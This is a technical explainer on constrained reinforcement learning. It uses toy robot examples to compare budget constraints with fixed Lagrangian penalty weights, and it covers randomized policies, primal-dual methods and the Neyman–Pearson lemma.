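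The slope is not negative, since a larger budget never reduces the achievable reward. Now take any policy π and set d′ = C(π). Its reward is at most P(C(π)), so

R(π) − λC(π) ≤ P(d) − λd.

This holds for every policy, so M(λ) + λd is at most P(d). M(λ) + λd is also at least P(d), because every penalized problem gives an upper bound on P(d), so the two are equal.

Finite problems do not need Slater's condition. The robot has no policy with a cost below 0, yet any λ of 3 or more gives a value match at a budget of 0. The condition can matter in an infinite problem. Suppose an agent chooses a single number a between 0 and 1, with reward √a and cost a. With a budget of 0, it must choose a = 0 and gets a reward of 0. For λ of at least ½, the penalized maximizer is a = 1/(4λ²), which is always positive, so no fixed weight makes the agent meet the budget. The bound M(λ) is 1/(4λ), which approaches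 the correct value of 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

The absence of a duality gap was already known in CMDP theory. Altman proved in the 1990s, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, that under suitable conditions a CMDP's linear program and the dual program for its multipliers have equal values. Paternain and colleagues used their theorem to justify training methods that adjust λ, and showed that it holds approximately for policies represented by neural networks.

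### What "equivalence" can mean here

Paternain and colleagues call the constrained and penalized problems equivalent and add that limits and weights trace the same Pareto front, the set of outcomes that no policy can improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Their proof supports slightly more than a value match. It also gives containment, because it produces an actual weight and not just a limiting value. It does not give recovery, since for the robot with a budget of 3.5, solving the dual problem returns λ = 1 and the correct value 7.5, but not the probability ½.

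The remark about the Pareto front is correct if we keep every tied maximizer for each weight. But a designer who tries many weights and keeps one deterministic policy for each will find only (0, 0), (2, 6) and (5, 9) on the robot's front, and will miss the points between them.

The paper's own experiment has the same feature. An agent on a grid must reach a goal by one of two bridges, and it loses 1 for each step outside the goal. The shorter route crosses the unsafe bridge, but the limit requires the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. When the researchers solved each penalized problem exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap was effectively zero, and the agent learned to use the safe bridge. A policy that used its full allowance would take the unsafe bridge in one run out of a hundred and earn slightly more on average. The missing reward is tiny because the limit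 lies so close to a corner of the frontier.

Two years later, the same four researchers stated the limitation in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They write that the constrained and penalized formulations are "not equivalent", and that one cannot always recover an optimal policy from the optimal multipliers even though there is no duality gap. The mathematics in the two papers is consistent, since the earlier paper compares the values of the two problems, while the later one examines whether solving the penalized problem yields a usable policy.

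### How much randomness a budget requires

The count used above for corners of the linear program's polytope also gives Altman's bound that n budgets never require randomizing in more than n states.

Each budget adds one row to the program, which we can write as an equation by adding a variable for the unspent part of the budget. If the program has a solution, it has one at a corner, where there are at most as many positive variables as equations. With k visited states and n budgets, this is k + n. Each visited state needs one positive variable for its first action, which leaves at most n for extra actions, whether in one state or spread over up to n states. A budget with anything left unspent also needs a positive variable, so only budgets that the policy spends in full can require randomness. The robot has one budget, and with d = 3.5 it randomizes only at the lobby.

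Versions of this bound also hold outside finite discounted problems. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, allow a countably infinite set of states and show that n budgets require at most n more actions than a deterministic policy uses. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the bound of n states for long-run averages rather than discounted totals, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

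The robot's runs end, so one more adjustment is needed. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) covers trials that change how they allocate treatments as results come in. It recasts the finite trial as an infinite discounted problem so that Altman's theorems apply. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, by Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), works directly with undiscounted totals in problems where a run can end in a state with no further costs. Some policies may never reach that state, such as one that keeps the robot circling the building forever. Under mild conditions, including an assumption that no such policy is optimal, Piunovskiy and Zhang show that an optimal solution mixes at most n + 1 deterministic policies.

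### Mixing two penalized policies

With one budget, n + 1 is two, which suggests a way to solve the constrained problem using only a solver for penalized ones. We find the critical weight, take one deterministic policy from just above it and one from just below, and mix them so that the expected cost is exactly d. If the two policies cost C_low and C_high, the expensive one gets probability

w = (d − C_low) / (C_high − C_low).

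For the robot with a budget of 3.5, this is (3.5 − 2)/(5 − 2) = ½. Both policies maximize R − λC at the critical weight, so the mixture does too, and its expected cost equals the budget. The mixture therefore meets the two conditions for optimality that Brooks and Geoffrion gave.

Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, use this method to schedule sensor transmissions over an unreliable channel. At each step, their scheduler picks one source to transmit or sends nothing. The goal is to minimize the long-run cost of acting on wrong estimates while keeping the transmission frequency within a limit. They prove that the best penalized value is piecewise linear in λ and that the transmission frequency is a step function of λ.

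The robot problem shows where both properties come from. Each deterministic policy's score R − λC is a straight line in λ: 0, 6 − 2λ, 3 − 3λ or 9 − 5λ. M(λ) is the highest of these at each λ. It falls at a rate equal to the cost of the highest-scoring policy, so that cost changes only where a different line becomes the highest.

A common way to find the critical weight is bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains it. Luo and Pappas point out that this is slow, because between jumps the cost does not change and so gives no hint of how far away the jump is. Their alternative is to guess the weight at which the lines of the two current policies cross. For the robot with a budget of 3.5, it goes as follows:

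1. Start with a weight of 0, which gives the line 9 − 5λ, and a weight above 3, which gives the line 0. The lines cross at λ = 1.8.
2. At λ = 1.8 the best policy is to take the storeroom only. It costs 2, which is within budget, so its line 6 − 2λ replaces the line 0.
3. The lines 9 − 5λ and 6 − 2λ cross at λ = 1. No policy scores higher there than these two, which both score 4, so λ = 1 is the critical weight.

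On the reward–cost plot, each guess is the slope of the straight line through the two current policies.

The method gives the exact optimum in a finite problem, but it does not turn the budget into a fixed penalty. The designer needs two policies and a probability w that depends on d. The weight λ = 1 is the same for every budget strictly between 2 and 5, so only w changes with the budget in that range.

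### One toss per junction or one toss per run

The robot can apply the probability ½ by tossing a coin when it reaches the lobby, or by tossing one at the start of the run to choose between the storeroom-only policy and the policy that takes both shortcuts. The two methods are equivalent here because the policies differ only at the lobby, which the robot reaches exactly once. More generally, Denardo and colleagues show that with n budgets, some optimal policy is a random draw from a list of at most n + 1 deterministic policies, in which each differs from the next in a single state.

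But the probabilities usually change in the conversion. For example, a different robot stands at a crossing and either waits or goes at each step. Going ends the run, and the discount factor is ½. A robot that always waits spends 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted steps at the crossing, and one that goes at once spends 1. If it tosses a fair coin at each step to decide, it spends 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 on average. To match this average with a single draw per run between "always wait" and "go at once", it must choose "always wait" with probability 1/3, since (1/3)·2 + (2/3)·1 = 4/3.

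Denardo and colleagues give the general formula for the probability of drawing "always take action a in this state". It is the discounted number of times the original policy takes a there, divided by the discounted number of visits to the state when the policy always takes a. For waiting, this is (2/3)/2 = 1/3.

The two versions have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected discounted reward and cost for any reward and cost functions. But a robot that tosses at each step typically waits for a moment and then goes, while one that draws once per run either goes at once or waits forever.

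Suppose the delivery robot has a separate budget for each shortcut, 1 for damage in the storeroom and 1.5 for damage in the lobby. The best policy takes each shortcut half the time and earns 4.5 on average. If the robot tosses a separate coin at each junction, the total cost of a run is 0, 2, 3 or 5, with equal probability. If it tosses one coin at the start to choose which one shortcut to take, every run costs 2 or 3. If that single toss instead decides whether it takes both shortcuts or neither, every run costs 0 or 5. All three are optimal because the budgets limit only expected cost, which is the same for each, but a designer who worries about the worst run would prefer the version that takes exactly one shortcut.

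Using fewer tosses also has practical advantages. Szepesvári notes that randomness is hard to justify in many applications because it raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. With one draw per run, each run follows a fixed rule and has only one random choice to log. A memoryless random policy may have to randomize infinitely often, but Feinberg and Shwartz prove that some optimal policy randomizes only during an initial period and is deterministic and memoryless afterwards.

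None of these methods keeps every run within budget. In the original problem with a single budget of 3.5, half of the robot's runs cost 2 and half cost 5, no matter where it tosses the coin. If a company tossed the coin once for each robot it sold, half of its robots would exceed the budget on every run, although the average over all robots would be exactly 3.5. If the designer instead requires every run to cost at most 3.5, the best policy is to take only the storeroom, and any λ between 1 and 3 recovers it.

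## A robot that must divide its time, and weights that have to move

For the robot with two shortcuts and a budget of 3.5, the critical weight λ = 1 determined only part of the best policy, since every maximizer took the storeroom. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues constructed a problem in which the critical weights determine no part of the best policy. They solve it by continually changing the weights while the agent acts.

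A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to site 1 or site 2 at the next step. From either site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and, subject to that, as much time as possible at the base. "Time" means the long-run share of steps, without discounting.

The robot spends shares x₀, x₁ and x₂ of its time at the base, site 1 and site 2. The reward is x₀. The requirements can be expressed as budgets: each step away from site 1 has a cost of 1, each step away from site 2 has a separate cost of 1, and the average of each cost can be at most 2/3.

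The two sites take up at least two thirds of the time, so the base can have at most one third. The optimum is therefore to spend a third of the time in each place. A robot can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two permitted moves. It can also go from the base to site 1 with probability p, leave site 1 with probability p and leave site 2 with probability 1 − p, for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

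If the robot starts at the base, these are the only optimal memoryless policies, and all of them randomize in three states although there are only two budgets. The bound of at most n randomized states for n budgets does not apply, because a policy that stays put at both sites has two separate sets of recurring states. With memory, the robot needs no randomness, because it can repeat the cycle base, site 1, site 1, base, site 2, site 2.

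### Every pair of weights

With a penalty weight for each cost, the robot maximizes

x₀ − λ₁(1 − x₁) − λ₂(1 − x₂) = x₀ + λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ − (λ₁ + λ₂).

The last bracket does not depend on the policy, so a step at the base is worth 1 and a step at each site is worth that site's weight. The robot can be at the base at most every other step.

| Weights | Long-run behaviour of the maximizers | Why it fails |
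|---|---|---|
| both below 1, λ₁ larger | alternate between the base and site 1 | never at site 2 |
| both below 1 and equal | at the base every other step, at either site in between | the sites share ½ instead of ⅔ |
| λ₁ = 1, λ₂ below 1 | any division between the base and site 1 | never at site 2 |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | stay at site 1 | never at site 2 or the base |
| equal and above 1 | stay at the sites, almost never at the base | no reward |
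| both equal to 1 | every policy | does not exclude anything |

The remaining cases are the same with the sites swapped. Only the pair (1, 1) has the optimal policy among its maximizers. At that pair the objective is x₀ + x₁ + x₂ − 2, which is −1 for every policy, so every policy is a maximizer and containment is, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues remark, a tautology. Finding the optimal policy among the maximizers still requires solving the original problem.

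This is unavoidable because the achievable shares form a quadrilateral with corners (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the optimum (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) lies inside it. A linear objective can have a maximum at an interior point only if it is constant over the whole quadrilateral.

### Weights that record the shortfall

Instead of fixing the weights, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues divide time into epochs of T₀ steps. During an epoch, the robot follows a policy that is optimal for the current weights. At the end, it adjusts each weight by a step size η times the amount by which the epoch's average cost exceeded the budget:

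new λᵢ = max(0, old λᵢ + η(average cost i − dᵢ)).

In the monitoring problem, the bracket equals one third minus the share of the epoch spent at site i. A neglected site's weight therefore rises until the robot goes there.

The following run has η = 0.6 and omits the few steps spent travelling between sites. Each row shows the weights at the start of an epoch.

| Epoch | λ₁ | λ₂ | Where the robot spends the epoch |
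|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | half at the base, half at site 1 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.95 | half at the base, half at site 2 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.85 | all at site 1 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.05 | all at site 2 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | half at the base, half at site 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.85 | half at the base, half at site 2 |

After the sixth epoch the weights return to 0.95 and 0.75, and the cycle repeats. Over the six epochs the robot spends exactly a third of its time in each place, although it doesn't follow an optimal policy in any of them.

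Each weight λᵢ records the robot's total shortfall, in steps, at site i. As long as neither weight is cut off at zero, λᵢ equals its starting value plus η/T₀ times that shortfall. If the weights stay within a fixed range, the total shortfall does too, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero.

In the paper's version, the agent learns all the policies it will need before it is put to use. The weights become part of the state, so a single policy takes the robot's position and the current weights as input. During training, the weights are drawn at random and the agent receives the penalized reward for those weights, which makes this an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The update rule runs only when the agent is in use, and starts from weights of zero.

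### What the moving weights guarantee

The main theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that Slater's condition holds, that no single step's cost differs from its budget by more than a constant B, and that the average cost in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. Under these assumptions, the agent's long-run average costs are within their budgets with probability one, and its expected long-run reward is at least the constrained optimum minus ηB²/2.

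With one budget, we can see where both parts come from. Let eₖ be the average cost in epoch k minus d. The update never leaves the weight below λₖ + ηeₖ, so after K epochs

(e₀ + … + e_{K−1})/K ≤ (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK).

The average overspend can therefore stay positive only if the weight grows in proportion to K. Slater's condition prevents this growth, because once the weights are far too large, each update on average moves them closer to their optimal values.

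For the reward, square the update:

λₖ₊₁² ≤ λₖ² + 2ηλₖeₖ + η²B².

Adding these up, and using the fact that λ_K² is not negative, shows that the average of λₖeₖ is at least −ηB²/2, apart from a term that vanishes as K grows. Every penalized problem gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum, so in expectation R(πₖ) − λₖeₖ is at least P(d) in every epoch. Averaging over epochs then gives the reward bound. (With several budgets, the published proof uses B² to bound the sum of the squared deviations, although the assumption bounds each deviation separately. For m budgets the safe reading is ηmB²/2.)

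The budgets considered so far limit an average over many runs. The probability-one guarantee is stronger because almost every individual run eventually meets its budgets, though it can violate them for a long time first. A smaller η tightens the reward bound but lets the robot fall further behind before it changes its behaviour, because one unit of weight corresponds to a shortfall of T₀/η steps.

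The unbiasedness assumption is hard to satisfy because the first steps of an epoch still depend on where the previous policy left the robot. An appendix replaces it with sufficiently long epochs and a condition on how fast the penalized bound grows as the weights move away from their optimal values. The budgets still hold with probability one, but the reward bound is slightly worse.

The authors simulated the three-place problem for 1,000 epochs of 10 steps, with η = 0.5. In epoch 989, the weight for site 1 rose above 1 and the probability of staying there jumped from 0 to 1. The running average of the share of time at site 1 was a third, although the share itself was not a third in any of the epochs they plotted.

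A second simulation used a 10-by-10 square with four regions, which the agent had to occupy for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. After a million training iterations, the agent completed 100 runs of 200,000 steps, with the weights updated after every step using η = 0.01. Every run met all four requirements. This supports the claim about budgets but does not test the claim about reward, because the reward was zero everywhere and the requirements took up only half the agent's time.

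Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) later extended the method to groups of agents in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*. They simulated up to 1,000 electricity users who share a limit on total demand. Each agent keeps its own copy of the weight and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' copies. When they switched off this communication, the same trained policies stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely. The method requires that no agent's actions affect another agent's state. They also stress that it permits temporary violations, so it suits a power grid that can absorb short spikes but not a task that must be safe at every step.

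### Learning the weights is not learning the policy

In the monitoring problem, the right penalty weights can be learned. The upper bound M(λ₁, λ₂) + (2/3)λ₁ + (2/3)λ₂ is a convex function of the weights with a single minimum at (1, 1). The update rule is a form of gradient descent on this bound, so the weights approach (1, 1) if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

The other claim, that *the right weights, once fixed, give the right policy*, is false here because every policy maximizes the penalized objective when the weights are (1, 1). The claim holds when the penalized problem has only one maximizer at the optimal weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that in that case the policies approach the optimal policy as the weights approach their optimal values, so their method is unnecessary.

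This is why a designer cannot stop the procedure and keep the current policy. In the six-epoch cycle, stopping after any epoch leaves a robot that ignores one of the sites forever. Fixing the weights at their averages also fails. Both average 0.85 over the cycle, and with those fixed weights the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two sites. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of actions, so the weights must keep changing for as long as the robot works.

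### Oscillation and timescales

Most practical methods alternate between making a small improvement to the policy and a small change to the weight, instead of solving the penalized problem again after each change of weight. Researchers call these *primal-dual* methods.

The two-action problem, in which the risky action had reward 1 and cost 1, shows why they tend to oscillate. With budget d, its Lagrangian is

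L = p − λ(p − d) = d − (λ − 1)(p − d).

Suppose both variables follow the gradient with step size η, so that p changes by −η(λ − 1) and λ changes by η(p − d). Until p or λ reaches a limit of its range, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution (p = d, λ = 1) by 1 + η², so the pair spirals outwards for every positive step size.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on the three-place problem for 400,000 rollouts of 10 steps. The weight for site 1 passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about rollout 390,000, because it had to relearn how to behave. Meanwhile the weight kept growing, so the temporary violations were larger than with a policy that takes the weights as input. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes the same lag in control-engineering terms. The weight behaves like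 an integral controller, which reacts to accumulated past error, while the policy it controls keeps changing.

A common suggestion is to change either the policy or the weight much more slowly than the other. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári tested both choices on a problem equivalent to the two-action problem with a budget of 0.5. At update k, the slow variable had a step size of 1/k and the fast one had a step size of 1/√k. When the policy was slow, its probability approached 0.5. When the weight was slow, the weight approached its optimal value, but the policy kept swinging between the two deterministic extremes.

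This happens because the fast variable has time to respond fully to the slow one. A fast policy becomes optimal for the current weight, which in this problem means p = 0 or p = 1. A fast weight rises when p is above the budget and falls when p is below it, which pushes a slow policy back toward the budget. In the extreme case, the weight always takes its best value against the current policy. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if λ can range from 0 to some cap, this best value jumps from 0 to the cap as the policy's cost crosses the budget.

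Szepesvári was surprised that nearly all two-timescale papers on CMDPs update the weight more slowly than the policy, including one by Tessler and colleagues and an influential 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar. He suggests that this choice simplifies the analysis and lets researchers reuse existing solvers for the policy. Updating the weights slowly does make them converge, so these papers can establish the first of the two claims without the second.

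His own recommendation has weaker support than the simulation suggests. The theorem that motivates it does not apply to this Lagrangian, and he knew of no complete analysis. Even in a noiseless problem with one state, he found the slow convergence and oscillations worrying.

### Averaging the policies

Although the current policy oscillates, the average over the whole sequence approaches the optimum if the right quantity is averaged. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write the average as a plain mean of the policies. If this means averaging the action probabilities in each place, the result fails on the six-epoch cycle. The robot stays at site 1 in one of the six policies and leaves in the other five, so the averaged policy stays there with probability 1/6. The same holds at site 2, and from the base the averaged policy goes to each site with probability 1/2. Under this policy, the robot spends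 only 3/11 of its time at each site, about 27% instead of the required 33%.

The policies should be averaged using their occupancy measures, as in the proof of the zero-duality-gap theorem. Over the cycle, the robot spends the equivalent of two epochs at site 1. It always stays during one full epoch and always leaves during two half-epochs, so the averaged policy stays with probability ½. The same calculation gives ½ everywhere, which is the fair-coin policy.

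This average is hard to compute for neural networks. Averaging the networks' parameters does not average their policies, and both Calvo-Fullana and colleagues and Moskovitz and colleagues reject parameter averaging. The usual substitute is to store every policy from training and draw one at random for each run, which reproduces the average occupancy measure. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that any single policy drawn may violate the constraints badly. In the monitoring problem, every run would neglect one site completely.

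Designers tend to deploy the last policy that training produced, but the guarantees for averages do not cover that policy. Researchers therefore looked for methods with *last-iterate convergence*, where the last policy itself approaches the optimum.

### Methods whose final policy converges

An early example is ReLOAD, an algorithm that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. It replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which in effect predicts how the other variable will change. In the two-action problem, this makes the variables spiral towards the solution instead of away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the ordinary method increases the squared distance from the solution by 1% per step, while the modified method eventually reduces it by about 1% per step.

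Moskovitz and colleagues prove that using the modified gradient for only the policy or only the weight is not always enough, so a designer cannot keep a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and change only the rule for the weight. Their theorem guarantees convergence when both use the modified gradient, but it gives no rate for general CMDPs.

The *augmented Lagrangian* method adds a quadratic penalty on overspending. For one budget, it maximizes

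R(π) − (β/2)·max(0, C(π) − d + λ/β)²

for some β > 0, and then updates λ. In the two-action problem the maximizer is p = d + (1 − λ)/β, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the only maximizer is p = d, so the right weight does give the right policy. A slightly wrong weight gives a slightly wrong policy instead of sending p to 0 or 1. With β = 10 and a budget of 0.3, for example, a weight of 0.9 gives p = 0.31.

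This does not make the fixed penalty r − λc work. The new objective contains the budget, and its quadratic term depends on the policy's total expected cost, so it is not the expected sum of any fixed per-step reward. Lu and colleagues derive an effective weight of max(0, λ + β(C(π) − d)) for each policy improvement. This weight still changes with the policy's cost, but the change is now built into the objective.

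They prove that the final policy comes within ε of the optimum, in both reward and constraint violation, after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁶. Halving the error can take 64 times as many evaluations. The proof for finite problems assumes that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. In their tests on a small grid world, the new method approached the optimum smoothly, while ReLOAD oscillated rapidly at first and converged later.

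*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, drops the assumption about starting states and reduces the number of gradient evaluations to roughly 1/ε³·⁵. It adds a small reward for randomness, which gives each penalized problem a single maximizer. The algorithm learns the weights, fixes them and then solves the penalized problem once more to get the policy it returns. With the added reward, learning the weights is enough to recover a policy, but that policy is optimal for a slightly altered problem. The designer has to make the added reward smaller to get closer to the original optimum.

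## Decisions whose stakes vary continuously, where each budget has its own weight

When the stakes of a decision vary continuously, each budget has a fixed penalty weight that reproduces its optimal policy without any randomness. Suppose a delivery robot comes to one shortcut on each run, and taking it has a cost of 1. The gain x from taking it depends on the day's traffic and is uniform between 0 and 1, and the robot knows x before it decides. A budget d between 0 and 1 is therefore the largest share of runs on which the robot can take the shortcut.

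With a penalty, taking the shortcut is worth x − λ and refusing it is worth 0, so the robot takes it when x exceeds λ. For λ between 0 and 1, this gives

C = 1 − λ

R = (1 − λ²)/2.

By Everett's theorem, this policy is also the best one for a budget of 1 − λ. Substituting λ = 1 − d gives the frontier, P(d) = d − d²/2. Its slope at d is 1 − d, the weight that recovers d.

For a budget of 0.3, the weight is 0.7. The robot takes the shortcut only when it gains more than 0.7, and its expected reward is 0.255. If it ignored x and took the shortcut on a random 30% of runs, it would earn 0.15. A tie occurs when x is exactly 0.7, but this has probability zero, so what the robot does then affects neither the expected reward nor the expected cost. Every policy that maximizes the penalized reward therefore has the same expected reward and cost, and solves the constrained problem.

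Everett's procedure of guessing a weight λ and checking the cost also works here. The cost falls steadily as λ rises, so the cost at each guess shows how far λ is from the right weight.

The right weight depends on how the gains are distributed. If traffic patterns change and the gains become uniform between 0.2 and 1.2, a robot with λ = 0.7 takes the shortcut on half its runs. Keeping to the budget of 0.3 now requires a weight of 0.9. A designer who fixed the weight has to notice the change and adjust the weight, which would be unnecessary if the designer had specified the budget instead.

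### Four possible gains

Now suppose that the gain can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each with probability ¼.

| Penalty weight λ | Gains for which the robot takes the shortcut | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| between 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| below 0.2 | all four | 1 | 0.5 |

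With a budget of 0.6, the best policy takes the shortcut whenever the gain is 0.6 or 0.8, which uses 0.5 of the budget. It uses the remaining 0.1 by taking the shortcut with probability 0.4 when the gain is 0.4, for an expected reward of 0.39. At λ = 0.4, this policy ties with policies that use any other probability when the gain is 0.4. A slightly larger weight reduces the reward to 0.35, and a slightly smaller one raises the cost to 0.75.

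More generally, suppose there are n equally likely gains, spaced evenly from 1/(n + 1) to n/(n + 1). The weights recover budgets of 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. For any finite n, they miss every budget in between, but the loss from rounding down to the nearest recoverable budget shrinks as n grows. Rounding down leaves less than 1/n unspent, and each unit of budget is worth less than 1, so the loss is below 1/n. With a hundred gains and a budget of 0.605, for example, the designer can choose a weight that gives a cost of 0.6 and loses about 0.002.

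The range of weights that recover the same budget shrinks too. With four gains, any λ between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a cost of 0.5. With n gains, this range has width 1/(n + 1), and in the continuous problem only one weight recovers each budget.

In the continuous problem, any error in the weight therefore makes the policy miss its budget, though a small error may do little harm. If the gains are uniform over a range of width w, an error of ε in the weight changes the cost by up to ε/w. With gains between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 changes the cost by 0.01. With gains between 0.495 and 0.505, the same error can switch the robot from never taking the shortcut to always taking it. Each budget still has its own weight in this narrower range, but the frontier is almost straight, and in practice the problem behaves like the two-action problem. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*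 (2024) likewise identifies the objective's curvature as a factor in how badly predictors trained with penalties violate their constraints, and in whether they need randomization.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved a problem with the same structure. A test classifies data x as either "signal" or "noise". Classifying pure noise as a signal is a false alarm. The aim is to detect as many real signals as possible while keeping the probability of a false alarm at or below d.

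Let p(x) be the probability density of the data when there is only noise, and q(x) the density when there is a signal. If the test declares a signal for all data in a region S, the penalized objective is

∫ [q(x) − λp(x)] dx, taken over S.

Each x contributes separately, so S should include the points where q(x) exceeds λp(x), or equivalently, where the *likelihood ratio* q(x)/p(x) exceeds λ. The threshold on the likelihood ratio is therefore a penalty weight. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test of this form has the highest detection probability of all tests with the same false-alarm probability.

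*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, derives the rule by economic reasoning. Extending S to a small neighbourhood of x adds detections in proportion to q(x) and false alarms in proportion to p(x). The extension is worthwhile if q(x) exceeds p(x) times the price of a false alarm, so the test depends on the ratio of the densities, not their difference. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use the inverse ratio, p(x)/q(x), and call it the "price" of including x, measured in false alarms per unit of detection.

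The shortcut problem is an instance of this one, apart from a factor of 2 in the reward. Suppose the data are a single number x between 0 and 1, with density 1 under noise and 2x under a signal, so the likelihood ratio is 2x. A false-alarm limit of 0.3 gives a threshold of 1.4 on this ratio, so the test declares a signal when x exceeds 0.7. Its detection probability is 0.51, twice the reward of 0.255 in the shortcut problem.

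Randomization helps only if the likelihood ratio has an *atom*, a single value that it takes with positive probability. For example, a test might have to decide from ten tosses whether a coin is fair or lands heads 70% of the time, while calling a fair coin biased at most 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio rises with the number of heads, from 2.28 for seven heads to 5.31 for eight and 12.40 for nine. With any threshold between 5.31 and 12.40, the test calls the coin biased after nine or ten heads. The false-alarm probability is then 1.1%, and the test detects a biased coin only 15% of the time. A threshold just below 5.31 adds the case of eight heads, which raises the false-alarm probability to 5.5%, above the 5% limit.

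The best test calls the coin biased after nine or ten heads, and does so with probability 0.89 after exactly eight. It uses the full 5% false-positive allowance and detects a biased coin 36% of the time. Shalizi attributes the cases where randomized tests help to "boring, merely-technical complications". That is reasonable for continuous data, but in this example randomization more than doubles the detection rate.

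The designer can also get nearly the same result without randomness. Ten tosses can produce exactly eight heads in 45 orders. The designer can pick 40 of these in advance and, when there are eight heads, call the coin biased only for those orders. This gives a false-alarm probability of 4.98% and still detects a biased coin 36% of the time. But all 45 orders have the same likelihood ratio, so no threshold selects only these 40, and no fixed weight recovers the test.

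### When deterministic policies suffice

If the data are continuous, an otherwise irrelevant detail can replace a coin toss exactly. *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) proves that every randomized rule has an equivalent deterministic one when there are finitely many decisions and finitely many possible distributions of the data, all of them atomless. The paper also extends the result to compact sets of decisions and to data that arrive in sequence, and gives counterexamples showing that it can fail with infinitely many distributions.

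In the shortcut problem, taking the shortcut on a random 30% of runs has a cost of 0.3 and a reward of 0.15. Taking it whenever x lies between 0.35 and 0.65 has the same cost and reward. A set of situations that matches both numbers is easy to find here, but for the general case, Dvoretzky and colleagues relied on Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Suppose several quantities, such as gain and cost, are spread over a space, with none of them concentrated at any single point. Each subset of the space then contains some amount of each quantity. By the theorem, the possible combinations of these amounts form a convex set, so if two combinations are achievable, every mixture of them is too.

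Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, proved a counterpart for sequential problems. They call a Markov decision process atomless if no single state has positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next state after any action. In a discounted atomless process with a fixed starting distribution and bounded rewards and costs, for every policy, including those that use memory and randomness, some deterministic memoryless policy has exactly the same expected reward and expected costs. This holds for any finite number of costs.

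The difficult step is showing that the reward–cost combinations of deterministic policies form a convex set. With only one quantity to match, it is enough to change one deterministic policy gradually into another, because the expected total then passes through every value in between. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that this is always possible in an atomless problem, and then add further quantities one at a time. Their proof does not use Lyapunov's theorem, so they can recover the theorem (for the kinds of space usual in this field) by applying their result to a one-step problem in which the agent either acts or does nothing, as in the shortcut problem.

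*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) gives two new proofs and also covers problems with atoms. To match m quantities, counting the reward as well as the costs, a policy only needs to randomize in each state among the actions of at most m + 1 deterministic policies. With one reward and one cost, that means up to three policies, although an optimal policy under one budget needs only two. In a finite problem, the achievable reward–cost points form a polygon. Matching a point inside it can require a mixture of three corners, but an optimal policy's point is on the frontier, where it lies on an edge between two corners.

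For the robot with two junctions, a budget of 3.5 cut across an edge of the polytope of occupancy measures and created a new corner where the policy had to randomize. In an atomless problem, requiring the expected costs to take particular values creates no such corners. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that the extreme points of the restricted set, which are the analogue of corners, are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies that meet the requirement.

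### A deterministic optimum that no weight recovers

These theorems guarantee that if an optimal policy exists, a deterministic one does too, but not that a fixed weight will recover it. For example, suppose that the shortcut always has a gain of 1 and a cost of 1, and that x is now an irrelevant number that the robot observes before deciding. The problem is still atomless. With a budget of 0.3, the deterministic policy of taking the shortcut whenever x is below 0.3 is optimal. But apart from x, this is the two-action problem, so no fixed weight recovers the policy.

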